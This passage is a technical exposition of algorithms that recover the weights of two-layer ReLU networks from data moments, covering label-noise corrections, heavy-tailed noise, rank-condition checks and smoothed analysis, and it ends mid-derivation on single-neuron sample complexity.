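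For normal inputs, the second-order method is the natural choice when the network has two or more outputs, and the fourth-order tensor is the natural choice when it has only one. The pure-neuron method is for symmetric inputs whose density is unknown, including those that are only roughly normal.

The main limitation of the pure-neuron route is that it does not handle biases. With a bias b, φ(t + b) − φ(−t + b) is no longer linear in t, so a linear fit no longer isolates half of the neuron. Treating the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, as is usually done, fails because the negated input would need the value −1 there. Borsoi and colleagues describe the work of Awasthi and colleagues as extending this approach to networks with biases and a single output, but the extension assumes normal inputs.

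*Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time* (Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff, 2018) gives a different algorithm for several outputs, found at about the same time. The algorithm also needs linearly independent output weights and normal inputs, but it handles a wider class of activations, including max(t, 0)² and other powers. It starts from a tensor decomposition, which gives each weight only up to sign. To choose the sign, it uses which samples make a neuron output zero. For the true weight w_i, some linear combination of the outputs is zero on exactly the samples where φ(w_i·x) is zero, but no linear combination is zero on exactly the samples where φ(−w_i·x) is zero.

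Bakshi and colleagues also treat noiseless networks with normal inputs and fewer outputs than neurons, if the hidden weights are linearly independent and no two a_i point in the same direction. When an input switches on only neuron i, its label is a positive multiple of a_i, so two labels that point in the same direction reveal a column of A. Such inputs become rare as the network grows. With perpendicular weights, about one input in 100 switches on exactly one of ten neurons, but with 30 neurons it is about one in 36 million. The running time grows exponentially with k, unlike that of the second-order method above.

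None of these methods applies if the inputs are symmetric with an unknown density and the network has fewer outputs than neurons. The pure-neuron method fails because there may be no combination of the outputs that isolates a neuron, and the other methods need a known density. Some requirement of this kind seems unavoidable without assumptions on the inputs. Bakshi and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary inputs, finding weights that fit noiseless labels is NP-hard even with two neurons if the labels span fewer than k dimensions. If the labels span k dimensions, an algorithm can find such weights in time polynomial in the number of samples for any fixed k.

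## Removing the effect of label noise

Averaging removes label noise from moments that contain the label once, but in moments that contain the label squared it leaves an error that does not shrink as the sample grows. If the true output is always 3 and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of the label y is 3, but the average of y² is 10 instead of 9.

Label noise with mean zero at every x does not change a moment that is linear in the label, such as E[y He_4(x)]. All the one-output methods and the second-order method for several outputs use only moments of this kind. They multiply and invert the moments after averaging, when the only remaining effect of the noise is sampling error. The pure-neuron test contains a squared label, so it needs a correction.

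### The shift in the pure-neuron test

For a combination ŷ = u·y of the outputs with linear fit g, the test computes

f(u) = 2E[ŷg xxᵀ] − E[ŷ² xxᵀ]

The fit g comes from E[yxᵀ], which contains the label once, so noise doesn't change g. The first term is therefore unaffected too. For the second term, write ŷ = ŷ_0 + u·ξ, where ŷ_0 is the combination without noise:

ŷ² = ŷ_0² + 2ŷ_0 (u·ξ) + (u·ξ)²

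Multiply by xxᵀ and average. The middle term gives zero because the noise has mean zero at every x. The last term gives E[(u·ξ)²] E[xxᵀ], because the noise is independent of x. The test therefore returns

f(u) = Σ_{i<j} c_i c_j N_ij − E[(u·ξ)²] E[xxᵀ]

For a pure neuron the sum is zero, but the shift remains.

With ten standard normal inputs, ten neurons with perpendicular unit weights, A = I, and independent noise of variance s² in each output, the shift for a unit vector u is −s²I. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is s²√10. Without noise, an even mixture of two neurons, u = (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2, gives ½N_12, where N_12 has −2/π in the first two diagonal positions, −1/π in the other eight, and ½ at (1, 2) and (2, 1). The norm of ½N_12 is 0.73. The two norms are equal when s² is about 0.23, so at that noise level a pure neuron looks as impure as an even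 mixture of two does without noise.

The algorithm still runs on these data, but the weights it recovers are wrong even with unlimited data, and nothing in its output shows this. With noise, T vec(U) = 0 requires U to be diagonal with trace zero, so the null space has dimension nine instead of ten. The algorithm still takes the ten smallest singular values. At s² = 0.23, the matrix for the tenth has off-diagonal entries of about −0.13 times its diagonal ones, although the correct matrices are all diagonal. The tenth singular value is 0.19 and the next is 0.71, so there appears to be a clear gap after the tenth.

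### The correction

The simpler second-moment test from the previous section provides an estimate of the noise variance. With noise,

E[ŷ²] − 2E[ŷx]ᵀ E[xxᵀ]⁻¹ E[ŷx] = E[(u·ξ)²] − Σ_{i<j} c_i c_j m_ij

For a pure neuron this is exactly the variance of u·ξ. Ge and colleagues multiply the left side by E[xxᵀ] and add it to the test. The noise terms cancel, which leaves

f(u) = Σ_{i<j} c_i c_j (N_ij − m_ij E[xxᵀ])

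The corrected test also equals the average of (g² − r²)(xxᵀ − E[xxᵀ]), where r = ŷ − g is the residual. This is the covariance between g² − r² and the products of input coordinates. Noise of constant variance raises the average of r² by the same amount at every input, which leaves the covariance unchanged. In code, the moments change only in step 3 of the procedure, where one subtracts the sample average of xxᵀ from each xxᵀ. Ge and colleagues also use half the samples to find the null space and the other half to find the signs and hidden weights, so that errors in the first stage are independent of the data in the second.

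In the two-neuron example from the previous section, E[xxᵀ] = 2.5I and m_12 = −½. If both outputs have independent noise of the same variance, the uncorrected T has rank two, no matter how small the noise is. The corrected T has rows ¾(2, 3, 1), (2, 3, 1) and −¾(2, 3, 1). It has rank one and the same null space as the noiseless T, so the algorithm returns the true weights.

With the correction, the argument that only pure neurons pass requires the matrices N_ij − m_ij E[xxᵀ] to be linearly independent. Independence of the N_ij is not enough. For example, suppose w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0, 1), and the input is ±(1, −1) or ±(2, −½), each with probability ¼. Then (w_1·x)(w_2·x) = −1 at every input, so N_12 = −E[xxᵀ] and m_12 = −1. The matrix N has full rank, but the corrected column is zero and every combination passes. On these inputs, the noiseless mixture φ(x_1) + φ(x_2) gives the same uncorrected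 value as a pure neuron with noise variance 1, and the correction removes both.

The augmented distinguishing matrix M is N with E[xxᵀ] added as an extra column. If M has full rank, no combination of the N_ij equals a multiple of E[xxᵀ] unless all its coefficients are zero. Ge and colleagues prove that, with exact moments, the corrected algorithm returns a network that computes the true function if M, A, W and E[xxᵀ] all have full rank.

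Full rank of M is sufficient but not always necessary, since full rank of N is enough for standard normal inputs. A failure would require coefficients b_ij, not all zero, with Σ b_ij N_ij = μI and μ = Σ b_ij m_ij. The trace of N_ij is (d + 2)m_ij, so taking traces of both sides gives (d + 2)μ = dμ. Hence μ = 0, and every b_ij is zero because N has full rank. The three weights at 0, 60 and 120 degrees from the previous section are therefore recoverable from noisy labels too, although M has four columns and only three distinct rows and so cannot have full rank.

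Ge and colleagues tested their method on random orthogonal weights with ten neurons, ten outputs and 10,000 samples. The mean squared error of the fitted network rose almost linearly with the noise, both for Gaussian inputs and for inputs from a symmetric mixture of two Gaussians.

### Noise that depends on the input

If the variance of the noise depends on the input, moments in which the label appears once are still unbiased, but the noise shifts the pure-neuron test even after the correction. Let v(x) be the variance of u·ξ at input x. Before the correction, the shift is −E[v(x) xxᵀ]. The correction adds back E[v(x)] E[xxᵀ], which leaves a shift of −Cov(v(x), xxᵀ). This is zero only if v(x) is uncorrelated with every product of two input coordinates.

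The table gives the norm of the test in the ten-neuron setting for several kinds of noise. In the third row, the noise has a standard deviation of half the size of the true output. In the fourth row, each label is a Poisson count, such as a number of detected photons, whose variance equals its mean.

| Combination and noise | Uncorrected test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron, no noise | 0 | 0 |
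| One neuron, constant variance 0.23 | 0.73 | 0 |
| One neuron, 50% relative error | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| One neuron, Poisson counts | 1.44 | 0.40 |
| Even mixture of two neurons, no noise | 0.73 | 0.42 |

With Poisson counts, even the corrected test barely distinguishes a pure neuron from an even mixture. A relative error of 10% leaves a remainder of only 0.01, which is probably harmless.

If someone can label inputs again, the method needs no noise correction. The previous section showed that g² − r² = −ŷ(x)ŷ(−x) for noiseless labels. If the errors at x and −x are independent, the average of −ŷ(x)ŷ(−x)xxᵀ equals Σ c_i c_j N_ij however the noise variance varies, because each label appears only once in the product. Labelling the same input twice and replacing ŷ² with the product of the two labels also works. Both approaches need only N to have full rank. Neither helps if errors repeat, for example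 if a labeller makes the same mistake both times.

### Heavy-tailed labels

An unbiased average can still be far off if a few extreme labels dominate it. If the product of the label and its multiplier has variance V, then by Chebyshev's inequality the average of n such products is off by more than b with probability at most V/(nb²). After reduction to ten dimensions, the fourth-order moment has 715 distinct entries. For all of them to be accurate with probability 99%, it is enough that each fails with probability at most 1/71,500, which Chebyshev's inequality guarantees with 71,500 V/b² samples. Normal data require far fewer samples, but for some heavy-tailed distributions the plain average needs nearly this many.

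Median-of-means does much better. It splits the samples into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the block averages. If each block has 4V/b² samples, its average is off by more than b with probability at most ¼. The median is off by more than b only if at least half the block averages are, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of blocks. Ninety blocks, or 360 V/b² samples, are enough for the 715 entries.

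This requires V to be finite. If the noise is independent of x and has finite variance, V is finite for normal inputs and every Hermite multiplier. If the noise variance grows fast enough with the size of the input, V can be infinite, and one has to clip, replacing values beyond a threshold with the threshold itself.

Clipping the labels can bias the moments, even when the noise has mean zero. Suppose the noise is +9 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, and we clip labels at 4. If the true output t is between 0 and 5, the average clipped label is 0.1 · 4 + 0.9(t − 1) = 0.9t − 0.5. The constant doesn't affect the Hermite moments of degree 1 and higher, but the factor 0.9 makes every estimated output weight 10% too small.

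Zheng instead clips the multiplier, which depends only on the input and on random numbers drawn by the algorithm. The noise has mean zero at each x, so its product with the multiplier averages to zero whether or not the multiplier is clipped. The bias therefore comes only from the network's true output. For a suitably normalised fourth-order moment, it is at most about 25/M, where M is the clipping threshold. The noise variance may depend on x and need not be bounded, as long as its average over x is finite. Halving the bias requires doubling M, which quadruples the bound on V. With this bound, reaching an error of b takes on the order of 1/b⁴ samples, compared with 1/b² if V were finite without clipping.

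The same trade-off arises when averaging other noisy quantities. *High-probability convergence of adaptive, proximal, and clipped Adam-type methods* (2026) finds that clipping noisy gradients is unnecessary when the tails are close to normal. In *Median-of-Means for Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Heavy-Tailed Games* (2026), median-of-means beat three clipping methods at every tail weight tested. However, the noise was symmetric and all three clipping methods used the same threshold, so better-tuned clipping might narrow the gap.

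Squared labels are more sensitive to heavy-tailed noise, because the average of (u·ξ)² has finite variance only if the noise has a finite fourth moment. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, does not. If each input is instead labeled twice with independent noise, the average product of the two labels has finite variance as long as the noise has a finite second moment, which is another reason to label inputs twice.

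### Sub-Gaussian noise

Bakshi and colleagues prove recovery theorems for three kinds of noise. The theorems all assume normal inputs and linearly independent hidden and output weights, so the network has at least as many outputs as hidden neurons.

In the mildest case, the noise entries are independent of each other and of the inputs, with mean zero and sub-Gaussian tails, which fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. The algorithm then finds both weight matrices to any accuracy ε, using a number of samples and a running time polynomial in d, the number of outputs, the condition numbers of both matrices, the noise level and 1/ε. The error in the output weights is measured relative to their overall size.

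As in the noiseless case, the algorithm starts with a tensor decomposition, which leaves the signs of the hidden weights open. Its moments contain the label once, so noise adds only sampling error at this stage. But even slight noise destroys the pattern of zero outputs that settles the signs in the noiseless method. Bakshi and colleagues instead compare two regressions for each neuron i:

1. Regress the labels on φ(ŵ_i·x), together with φ(ŵ_j·x) and φ(−ŵ_j·x) for every other neuron j.
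2. Do the same with φ(−ŵ_i·x) in place of φ(ŵ_i·x).
3. Keep the sign whose regression leaves the smaller sum of squared residuals over all outputs.

Including both signs for the other neurons lets the regressions determine each neuron's sign separately, so 2k regressions replace a search through 2^k sign patterns. With the right sign, the regression can reproduce the whole network and leaves only noise. With the wrong sign, it would have to build φ(w_i·x) from φ(−w_i·x) and the other features. Since φ(w_i·x) and φ(−w_i·x) differ by the linear function w_i·x, this is possible only if w_i is a linear combination of the other weights. The algorithm and proof choose the sign with the smaller residual, although the paper's introduction states the opposite. The first moment would also give the signs, since it contains the label only once.

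Finally, a least-squares regression of the labels on the recovered hidden values gives the output weights.

### Arbitrary noise independent of the inputs

The next theorem drops every assumption about the noise except independence from the inputs. The errors can have a non-zero mean, arbitrarily heavy tails, or a fixed pattern across samples. Plain averages then fail because a single error of a million can swamp the rest. Bakshi and colleagues keep only the sign of each noisy value, so that no sample counts for more than any other:

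1. Combine the outputs into about k random mixtures, to reduce the number of unknowns. These mixtures are Sy for a random matrix S.
2. Guess a left inverse of SA from a fine grid of matrices. If the guess is right, multiplying Sy by it gives the hidden values φ(w_i·x), each with an error that is almost independent of x.
3. Add normal noise on the scale of these errors, and record only whether each result is positive or negative.
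4. For each neuron, find the unit vector w that maximises the sum of ±w·x over the samples, where ± is the recorded sign.
5. Regress the labels on the resulting hidden values, and keep the guess with the best fit.

Step 3 adds extra noise because, without it, an error of −1,000 would make the sign negative regardless of φ(w_i·x). With the extra noise, a larger φ(w_i·x) always makes a positive sign somewhat more likely. The maximizer in step 4 is the average of ±x, scaled to length one. By Stein's identity, the expected value of this average is a positive multiple of w_i, so step 4 is again a first-moment estimate, with signs in place of labels.

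One has to extend the published grid, which contains only positive numbers, because a left inverse usually has negative entries too.

Collect the labels of all n samples in a matrix Y with one row per output, the inputs in X and the errors in E. If the network has m outputs, the theorem guarantees that the fitted weights Â and Ŵ satisfy

‖Y − Âφ(ŴX)‖_F ≤ ‖E‖_F + O((σ ε √(nm) ‖E‖)^{1/2})

where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E. The introduction takes σ to be the largest singular value of A and the proof takes the smallest, but a smaller ε makes up the difference. If the errors are spread evenly over the outputs and are not much smaller than the signal, the fitted network's misfit is at most 1 + O(√ε) times that of the true network.

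This theorem bounds the error in the fit but not in the weights. Bakshi and colleagues show that the right guess gives accurate hidden weights, but the algorithm chooses among guesses by fit, and the theorem doesn't rule out a wrong guess that fits equally well. The running time is also prohibitive, because the algorithm tries (κ/ε)^{O(k²)} guesses, where κ is the condition number of A. With k = 3 neurons and κ/ε = 100, that would be 10¹⁸ guesses even if the constant in the exponent were 1.

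### Sparse corruption

In the third case, most label entries are exactly right, and the rest, in random positions, can be wrong by any amount. Median-of-means doesn't help because the wrong entries may be a constant fraction of the total. For example, if 1% of the labels are corrupted, a block of a few hundred samples almost certainly contains some of them.

The algorithm uses the redundancy among the outputs. Without corruption, Y = Aφ(WX) has rank k, however many outputs and samples there are. The corruption adds a sparse matrix, and by a known theorem, one can separate a low-rank matrix from a sparse one exactly under suitable conditions. Bakshi and colleagues verify these conditions for the network, separate the two matrices, and run their noiseless algorithm on the low-rank part. This recovers the weights exactly, up to order and positive scale, in polynomial time.

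The conditions require far more outputs than neurons. The columns of A must be perpendicular unit vectors, and no single output may carry much of their weight, because a corrupted entry there would be indistinguishable from a genuine one. The required number of outputs grows with the fourth power of the condition number of W and with the cube of log n. Even in the best case, with perpendicular hidden weights, evenly spread output weights and every hidden constant equal to 1, ten neurons and 100,000 samples would need about 31,000 outputs. The theorem also assumes that the uncorrupted entries are exact. Small errors in every label would make the clean part only approximately low-rank, so the exact separation would no longer apply.

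## Checking the rank conditions

Each route needs certain matrices to have full rank. If one does not, the algorithm usually still returns a network, but its weights may be badly wrong. One can compute some of these matrices directly from the data. The others depend on the unknown weights, so one has to judge their rank from the moments, or build them from the estimated weights after the algorithm finishes.

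| Matrix | Needed for | Failure means | Sign in the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[xxᵀ] | Every route | The inputs don't vary in some direction | An eigenvalue near zero |
| W | One output; second-order method; pure-neuron method with more than k outputs | One weight vector is a combination of others | Too few clear singular values in M_2 or E[yxᵀ] |
| M_2 | One output, without biases | W fails, or some output weight is near zero | An eigenvalue lost in the sampling error |
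| A | Pure-neuron method | Fewer outputs than neurons, or dependent columns | No singular value of T near zero |
| N | Pure-neuron method, exact labels | The inputs don't tell some pairs of neurons apart | More than k singular values of T near zero |
| M | Pure-neuron method, noisy labels (sufficient) | The noise correction may cancel part of the test | The same, in the corrected T |

A rank failure in E[xxᵀ] is the easiest to repair. If two input coordinates are always equal, like neighbouring pixels in a border, only the sum of their weights affects the output, so no method can find the two weights separately. Dropping the directions with zero eigenvalues gives a smaller problem with the same predictions. A direction with little variation is a milder case. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the others 1, the error in its weight is about 100 times as large as in the others.

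A small eigenvalue of the moment matrix M_2 can come from nearly parallel neurons, or from a neuron with a small output weight even if its direction is well separated from the others. For two neurons 10 degrees apart with output weights 1 and 1, the eigenvalues of M_2/c_2 are 1.985 and 0.015, so modest sampling error hides the second neuron. If the output weights are 1 and −1, the eigenvalues are 0.17 and −0.17, which are much easier to detect.

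With several outputs, the rank of E[yxᵀ] can be smaller than the number of neurons. Since E[yxᵀ] = ½AW E[xxᵀ], this happens if either A or W is rank-deficient. When the labels are nearly noiseless, the rank of E[yyᵀ] shows which, because it normally equals the rank of A. This is because the hidden values of neurons whose weight vectors lie on different lines are linearly independent as functions, even when the weight vectors are linearly dependent. For example, three neurons with weights at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in the plane and linearly independent output vectors give rank two for E[yxᵀ] and rank three for E[yyᵀ].

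### Judging a gap

Because of sampling error, even singular values that should be zero come out nonzero, so we need a threshold for treating them as zero. A simple choice is half the Frobenius norm of the difference between the estimates of T from two halves of the data. This estimates the error in T computed from all the samples, and no singular value can move by more than the true error. The k smallest singular values should lie below the threshold and the next one well above it.

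Ge and colleagues prove that the distance between the projections onto the estimated and true null spaces is at most √2 times the error in T divided by the smallest non-zero singular value of T. If the error is a tenth of that singular value, the distance is at most about 0.14. They also prove that this singular value is at least s_min(M) · s_min(A)². The square appears because the columns of T correspond to products of two outputs, so an output matrix with s_min = 0.1 can shrink the singular value a hundredfold.

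A clear gap in the singular values of T at the expected position does not guarantee that the method will recover the weights. For example, if a network has three neurons and three outputs, and a_3 = a_1 + a_2, then A has rank two and some nonzero vector u_0 satisfies u_0ᵀA = 0. The null space of T then contains u_0vᵀ + vu_0ᵀ for every v. These matrices form a three-dimensional space, the dimension expected from three pure neurons, but none of them isolates a neuron. They all have rank at most two, so the Y in XY⁻¹ has no inverse and the next step fails. The problem is also visible in E[yxᵀ], which has rank two instead of three.

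The exact eigenvalues in the simultaneous diagonalisation are real, so a complex pair means that sampling error exceeds the gap between two of them. In the one-output route without biases, they are −(u·w_i)², so they must lie between −1 and 0 when u is a unit vector. If two eigenvalues stay close in every random draw, the cause is the network. In the second-order method for several outputs, the eigenvalues are (u·a_i)/(v·a_i), so two of them are equal for every u and v if their output vectors are proportional, including when they are opposite. In the pure-neuron method, the usual problems are a poorly conditioned A and a null space of the wrong dimension.

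### The distinguishing matrix for perpendicular weights

N is easy to compute by hand when the inputs are standard normal and the weights are the coordinate axes, w_i = e_i. The coordinates x_1 and x_2 have opposite signs on half of all inputs, and the signs are independent of the sizes. This gives the entries of N_12 that the previous section used:

- at (1, 2) and (2, 1): ½ E[x_1²] E[x_2²] = ½
- at (1, 1) and (2, 2): −½ E[|x_1|³] E[|x_2|] = −½ · 2√(2/π) · √(2/π) = −2/π
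- at the other diagonal positions: −½ (E|x_1|)² = −1/π
- zero elsewhere, since those averages contain an odd power of an independent coordinate

To find the smallest singular value of N, take a combination Σ b_ij N_ij whose coefficients have squares summing to one, and make it as small as possible. Each b_ij appears, halved, in two off-diagonal positions. Write S for the sum of all the coefficients and r_l for the sum of those whose pair contains neuron l. Then the squared norm of the combination is

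½ Σ b_ij² + (1/π²) Σ_l (S + r_l)²

The first term is ½. The second term is zero if every r_l is zero, for example when b_12 = b_34 = ½ and b_23 = b_14 = −½. So s_min(N) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for every k = d ≥ 4, including k = d = 10.

The augmented matrix M has the identity as an extra column, which can cancel the diagonal entries. For k = d = 10, the sum of all 45 columns of N has diagonal entries −54/π ≈ −17.2, and adding 17.2 times the identity cancels them. The 90 off-diagonal entries of ½ remain, with norm 4.74. The coefficients have norm √(45 + 17.2²) ≈ 18.5, so the ratio of the two norms is 0.257. Choosing the multiple of the identity optimally gives s_min(M) = 0.256. As the network grows, s_min(M) falls roughly like π/k, and it is 0.03 for k = d = 100.

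Going from N to M therefore worsens the conditioning by a factor of almost three, and this factor enters the guarantee for noisy labels. In this example the algorithm avoids the loss because the corrected T uses the columns N_ij − m_ij E[xxᵀ], which here are N_ij + I/π. Their diagonal entries are −1/π for the two neurons and zero elsewhere, so the squared norm of a combination is ½ Σ b_ij² + (1/π²) Σ_l r_l², and the smallest singular value is still 1/√2. The largest drops from 8.1 to 1.5. The bound gives a gap of 0.26 in T, and the true gap is 0.71.

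Other inputs can make the cost real. On the four-point distribution in the previous section, the correction cancelled the only column of N completely.

### Duplicate and nearly duplicate weights

If w_1 = w_2, then N_12 is zero and N_1j = N_2j for every other neuron j. With ten neurons, the rank of N drops from 45 to 36, and the null space of T grows from 10 dimensions to 19. This case is harmless once noticed, because the network is equivalent to a nine-neuron network in which one neuron with output vector a_1 + a_2 replaces the first two. E[yxᵀ] has rank nine, so reducing the outputs to nine dimensions and running the algorithm gives the correct function.

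Nearly equal weights are worse. For standard normal inputs and unit weights at an angle θ, Ge and colleagues derive

N_ij = (1/π) [(θ cos θ − sin θ) I + θ (w_iw_jᵀ + w_jw_iᵀ) − sin θ (w_iw_iᵀ + w_jw_jᵀ)]

For small θ, the terms of order θ and θ² in the column cancel, so with ten inputs its norm is about 0.52 θ³. The norm is 1.46 at a right angle, 0.0028 at 10 degrees and 0.0000028 at one degree. Since s_min(N) can't be larger than the norm of the shortest column, it is also at most 0.0000028 at one degree.

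Suppose neurons 1 and 2 are 10 degrees apart and the other eight weights are perpendicular to both and to each other. Then N has one singular value of at most 0.003 and eight between 0.09 and 0.18. If the error in T is 0.02, only the smallest of these is indistinguishable from zero, so 11 singular values appear to be zero instead of ten. The extra null-space matrix is z_1z_2ᵀ + z_2z_1ᵀ, which involves only the two close neurons. The diagonalisation still finds the other eight z_i, but it returns mixtures or a complex pair in place of z_1 and z_2. Each neuron is therefore worth checking separately before discarding the whole fit.

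### Fewer outputs than neurons

The pure-neuron method typically fails when there are more neurons than outputs (k > l), because the null space of T contains only zero. If N has full rank, any matrix U in the null space satisfies a_iᵀUa_j = 0 for every pair i ≠ j, so Ua_1 is perpendicular to a_2, …, a_k. Typically, every set of k − 1 output vectors spans the whole output space, so Ua_1 must be zero. The same argument gives Ua_i = 0 for every i, so U = 0 and T has full column rank. An implementation that still takes the singular vectors for the l smallest singular values will return l meaningless neurons.

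With normal inputs, the second-order method needs only two outputs, provided no two output vectors are proportional. If some are, one can take a random linear combination of the outputs and apply the fourth-order method for a single output.

A third option, for noiseless labels, is the search by Bakshi and colleagues for inputs that switch on a single neuron. It finds the weights exactly in four steps:

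1. Search for labels that are positive multiples of each other, and group them by direction. With probability one, two labels from inputs that switch on several neurons are not parallel.
2. Take one label from each group as the output vector â_i. Its scale is arbitrary.
3. Write every label in group i as c_j â_i. Since only neuron i is on, c_j = w_i·x_j for a suitably scaled w_i, and d such samples determine w_i by a linear system.
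4. Scale each w_i to length one, compute the hidden values for all samples and solve a linear system for A.

For example, suppose a network has two outputs and three neurons with output weights a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (0, 1) and a_3 = (1, 1). Inputs that switch on only neuron 1, with hidden values 2 and 5, give the labels (2, 0) and (5, 0), which have the same direction. An input that switches on the first two neurons gives a label like (2, 0.7), whose direction will not recur.

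The method is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the time and samples it needs grow exponentially in k but only polynomially in d and the number of outputs. With ten perpendicular weights and d = 50, each neuron needs 50 samples in which it alone is active. Each of the 2^10 sign patterns is equally likely, so this takes about 51,000 samples on average. The proof must also cover weights that are far from perpendicular, so it considers only inputs for which Wx is very short. In that region the density of Wx is almost constant, and all 2^k sign patterns are about equally likely. The resulting bound contains the factor (kκ)^{2k}, where κ is the condition number of W. For ten neurons this factor is 10²⁰ even at κ = 1, so the bound is not a useful estimate of the samples needed in good cases.

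The theorem allows two neurons to have opposite output vectors u and −u, but the proof doesn't cover this case. An input that activates both neurons has a label that is a multiple of u, so the method groups it with the labels of inputs that activate only one of them, which makes the linear system inconsistent. The method also fails with any label noise, because noisy labels are never exactly parallel.

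### More neurons than inputs

If k > d, M_2 can't have rank k, and typically all its eigenvalues are clearly non-zero. So if none of them is small, the network may have more neurons than inputs.

The pure-neuron method can work with up to d + 1 neurons, one more than the input dimension. N has d(d + 1)/2 distinct rows and k(k − 1)/2 columns, so it can have full column rank only if k ≤ d + 1. The three neurons in the plane reach this limit, with d = 2 and k = 3.

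Tensors work in many more cases, because linearly dependent vectors can have independent tensor powers. In the plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are dependent. Their squares wwᵀ have entries (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) at positions (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), and these are independent. The general algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues needs only the powers w_i^{⊗ℓ} to be independent, because it reshapes the moment of order 2ℓ + 2 so that these powers replace the weights in Jennrich's algorithm. The powers lie in a space of dimension C(d + ℓ − 1, ℓ), the number of ways to choose ℓ items from d with repetition.

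The table below lists the requirements for ten inputs and ReLU neurons without biases. The last column compares the number of samples needed for the same relative accuracy in the moment, accounting for the growth of the coefficient c_m with the order.

| ℓ | Most neurons possible | Order of the moment | Entries | Samples, relative to ℓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 55 | 6 | 1 million | 23 |
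| 3 | 220 | 8 | 100 million | 250 |

If no two weights are parallel, ℓ = k − 1 always works for k neurons. For each j ≠ i, there is a linear function that vanishes at w_j but not at w_i. The product of these k − 1 functions is a polynomial of degree k − 1 that is non-zero at w_i and zero at every other weight, so w_i^{⊗(k−1)} can't be a linear combination of the other weights' tensor powers. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the data identify the parameters up to signs whenever no two weights are parallel and no output weight is zero. For ten neurons this argument uses a moment of order 20, so it doesn't establish whether recovery is practical.

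Higher powers also help little when weights nearly coincide. A matrix whose columns are two unit vectors 10 degrees apart has a smallest singular value of 0.12. Replacing the columns with their tensor squares raises this to 0.17, and using their cubes raises it to 0.21.

### Smoothed analysis

Since the conditions depend on unknown weights, theorists ask how often they fail. Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced, lets an adversary choose the worst possible problem and then adds a small random perturbation. An algorithm passes if it succeeds on the perturbed problem with high probability. This standard is harder to meet than success on purely random problems, because the perturbed problem keeps most of the adversary's structure.

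Ge and colleagues prove two results of this kind. In the first, the inputs are standard normal, k is at most d/5, and every entry of W receives independent normal noise of standard deviation ρ. With probability exponentially close to one, s_min(M) is at least some polynomial in ρ, 1/d and the inverse of the length of the longest weight vector. In the second, W is fixed with full rank, k is at most d/7, and the input distribution is symmetric but otherwise arbitrary. The perturbation replaces an input, with a small probability λ, by a draw from a normal distribution with a random covariance. For ReLU networks with more neurons than inputs, Awasthi and colleagues show that perturbing the weights suffices when the number of neurons is at most 99% of the limit C(d + ℓ − 1, ℓ), for fixed ℓ.

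The proof for the weights measures how far each column of M lies from the span of the others. If all these distances are large, so is M's smallest singular value. The randomness in w_i and w_j should push N_ij out of the span of the other columns. But the identity column contains no randomness, and N_12 and N_13 share w_1, so fixing one removes part of the randomness in the other. A sharper version of the distance bound handles the identity column, and the argument separates the shared randomness before applying this bound.

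A polynomial lower bound can still be very small. If d = 50 and the adversary chooses w_1 = w_2, noise with ρ = 0.01 in every entry turns the two weights about 6 degrees apart. By the formula for N_ij, the column then has norm 0.0008, about 3,000 times smaller than for perpendicular weights. The matrix has full rank, as the theorem guarantees, but a dataset of ordinary size would be too small to detect it.

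The theorems show that almost any perturbation removes an exact failure of the rank conditions. They don't show that real problems are far from failure, because real weights and inputs are not random perturbations of anything. Training may make neurons similar, and a dataset may contain coordinates that are equal by construction. Bakshi and colleagues cite repeated observations that trained networks have correlated, low-rank weights, which is the structure a perturbation would have to destroy. The limits of d/5 and d/7 on the number of neurons also exclude the experiments of Ge and colleagues, which succeeded with as many neurons as inputs, so these limits probably reflect the proof more than the algorithm.

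An experimenter who can request labels can improve N by carrying out one of the perturbations, replacing 5% of the inputs with random normal ones. The experimenter can't perturb the unknown weights, or the inputs of a dataset that is already labeled.

### A checklist

1. Compute the eigenvalues of E[xxᵀ] and drop directions in which the inputs hardly vary.
2. Compute M_2 or E[yxᵀ] on two halves of the data, use the difference as the scale of the error, and count the singular values above it. With several outputs, compare the count with the rank of E[yyᵀ].
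3. On the pure-neuron route, look for exactly k small singular values of T, and check that the matrices they give are invertible.
4. Repeat the diagonalisation with several random draws. Reject complex eigenvalues, and treat pairs that stay close in every draw as unresolved.
5. Build N, or the corrected columns if the labels are noisy, from the estimated weights and the observed inputs. This needs no labels. A tiny column identifies the pair of neurons to distrust.
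6. Run the whole algorithm on each half of the data separately and match the neurons. Weights that differ between the halves are not determined by a sample of this size.
7. Generate artificial labels from the estimated network on the real inputs, add noise of the estimated size, and run the algorithm again. If it can't recover weights that are known, the original estimate deserves no trust.
8. Predict the labels of samples that played no part in the fit.

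In the last test, the mean squared error on held-out samples should equal the noise variance s². If some inputs have two labels, half the mean squared difference between those labels estimates s². For n held-out samples and normal noise, the standard error of the mean squared error is about s²√(2/n), or 1.4% of s² for 10,000 samples. A mean squared error clearly above s² means that the network is wrong. This test catches errors that step 6 misses, such as the bias from an uncorrected noise term, which affects both halves alike.

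The absence of an excess over the noise level is weaker evidence about the weights. Ge and colleagues varied the condition number of W or A with 20,000 samples. The errors in the weights were steady at first and fluctuated once the conditioning became poor, but the prediction error stayed low throughout. In the first section's example, replacing two neurons at an angle of 10 degrees with a single neuron raised the mean squared error by only 0.0003. With s² = 1, that excess equals one standard error at about 25 million held-out samples. Comparing the squared errors of the one-neuron and two-neuron fits on the same samples takes only about 14,000 samples to reach the same point, because most of the noise cancels in the difference.

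## How many samples are needed and how error grows with noise

### One neuron

For a single neuron and a large sample, the error of the moment estimator takes only a few lines to work out. Let y = φ(w·x) + ξ, where w has length one, x is standard normal and the noise has variance s². Because 2φ(t) = t + |t|, doubling the labels gives

2y = w·x + |w·x| + 2ξ

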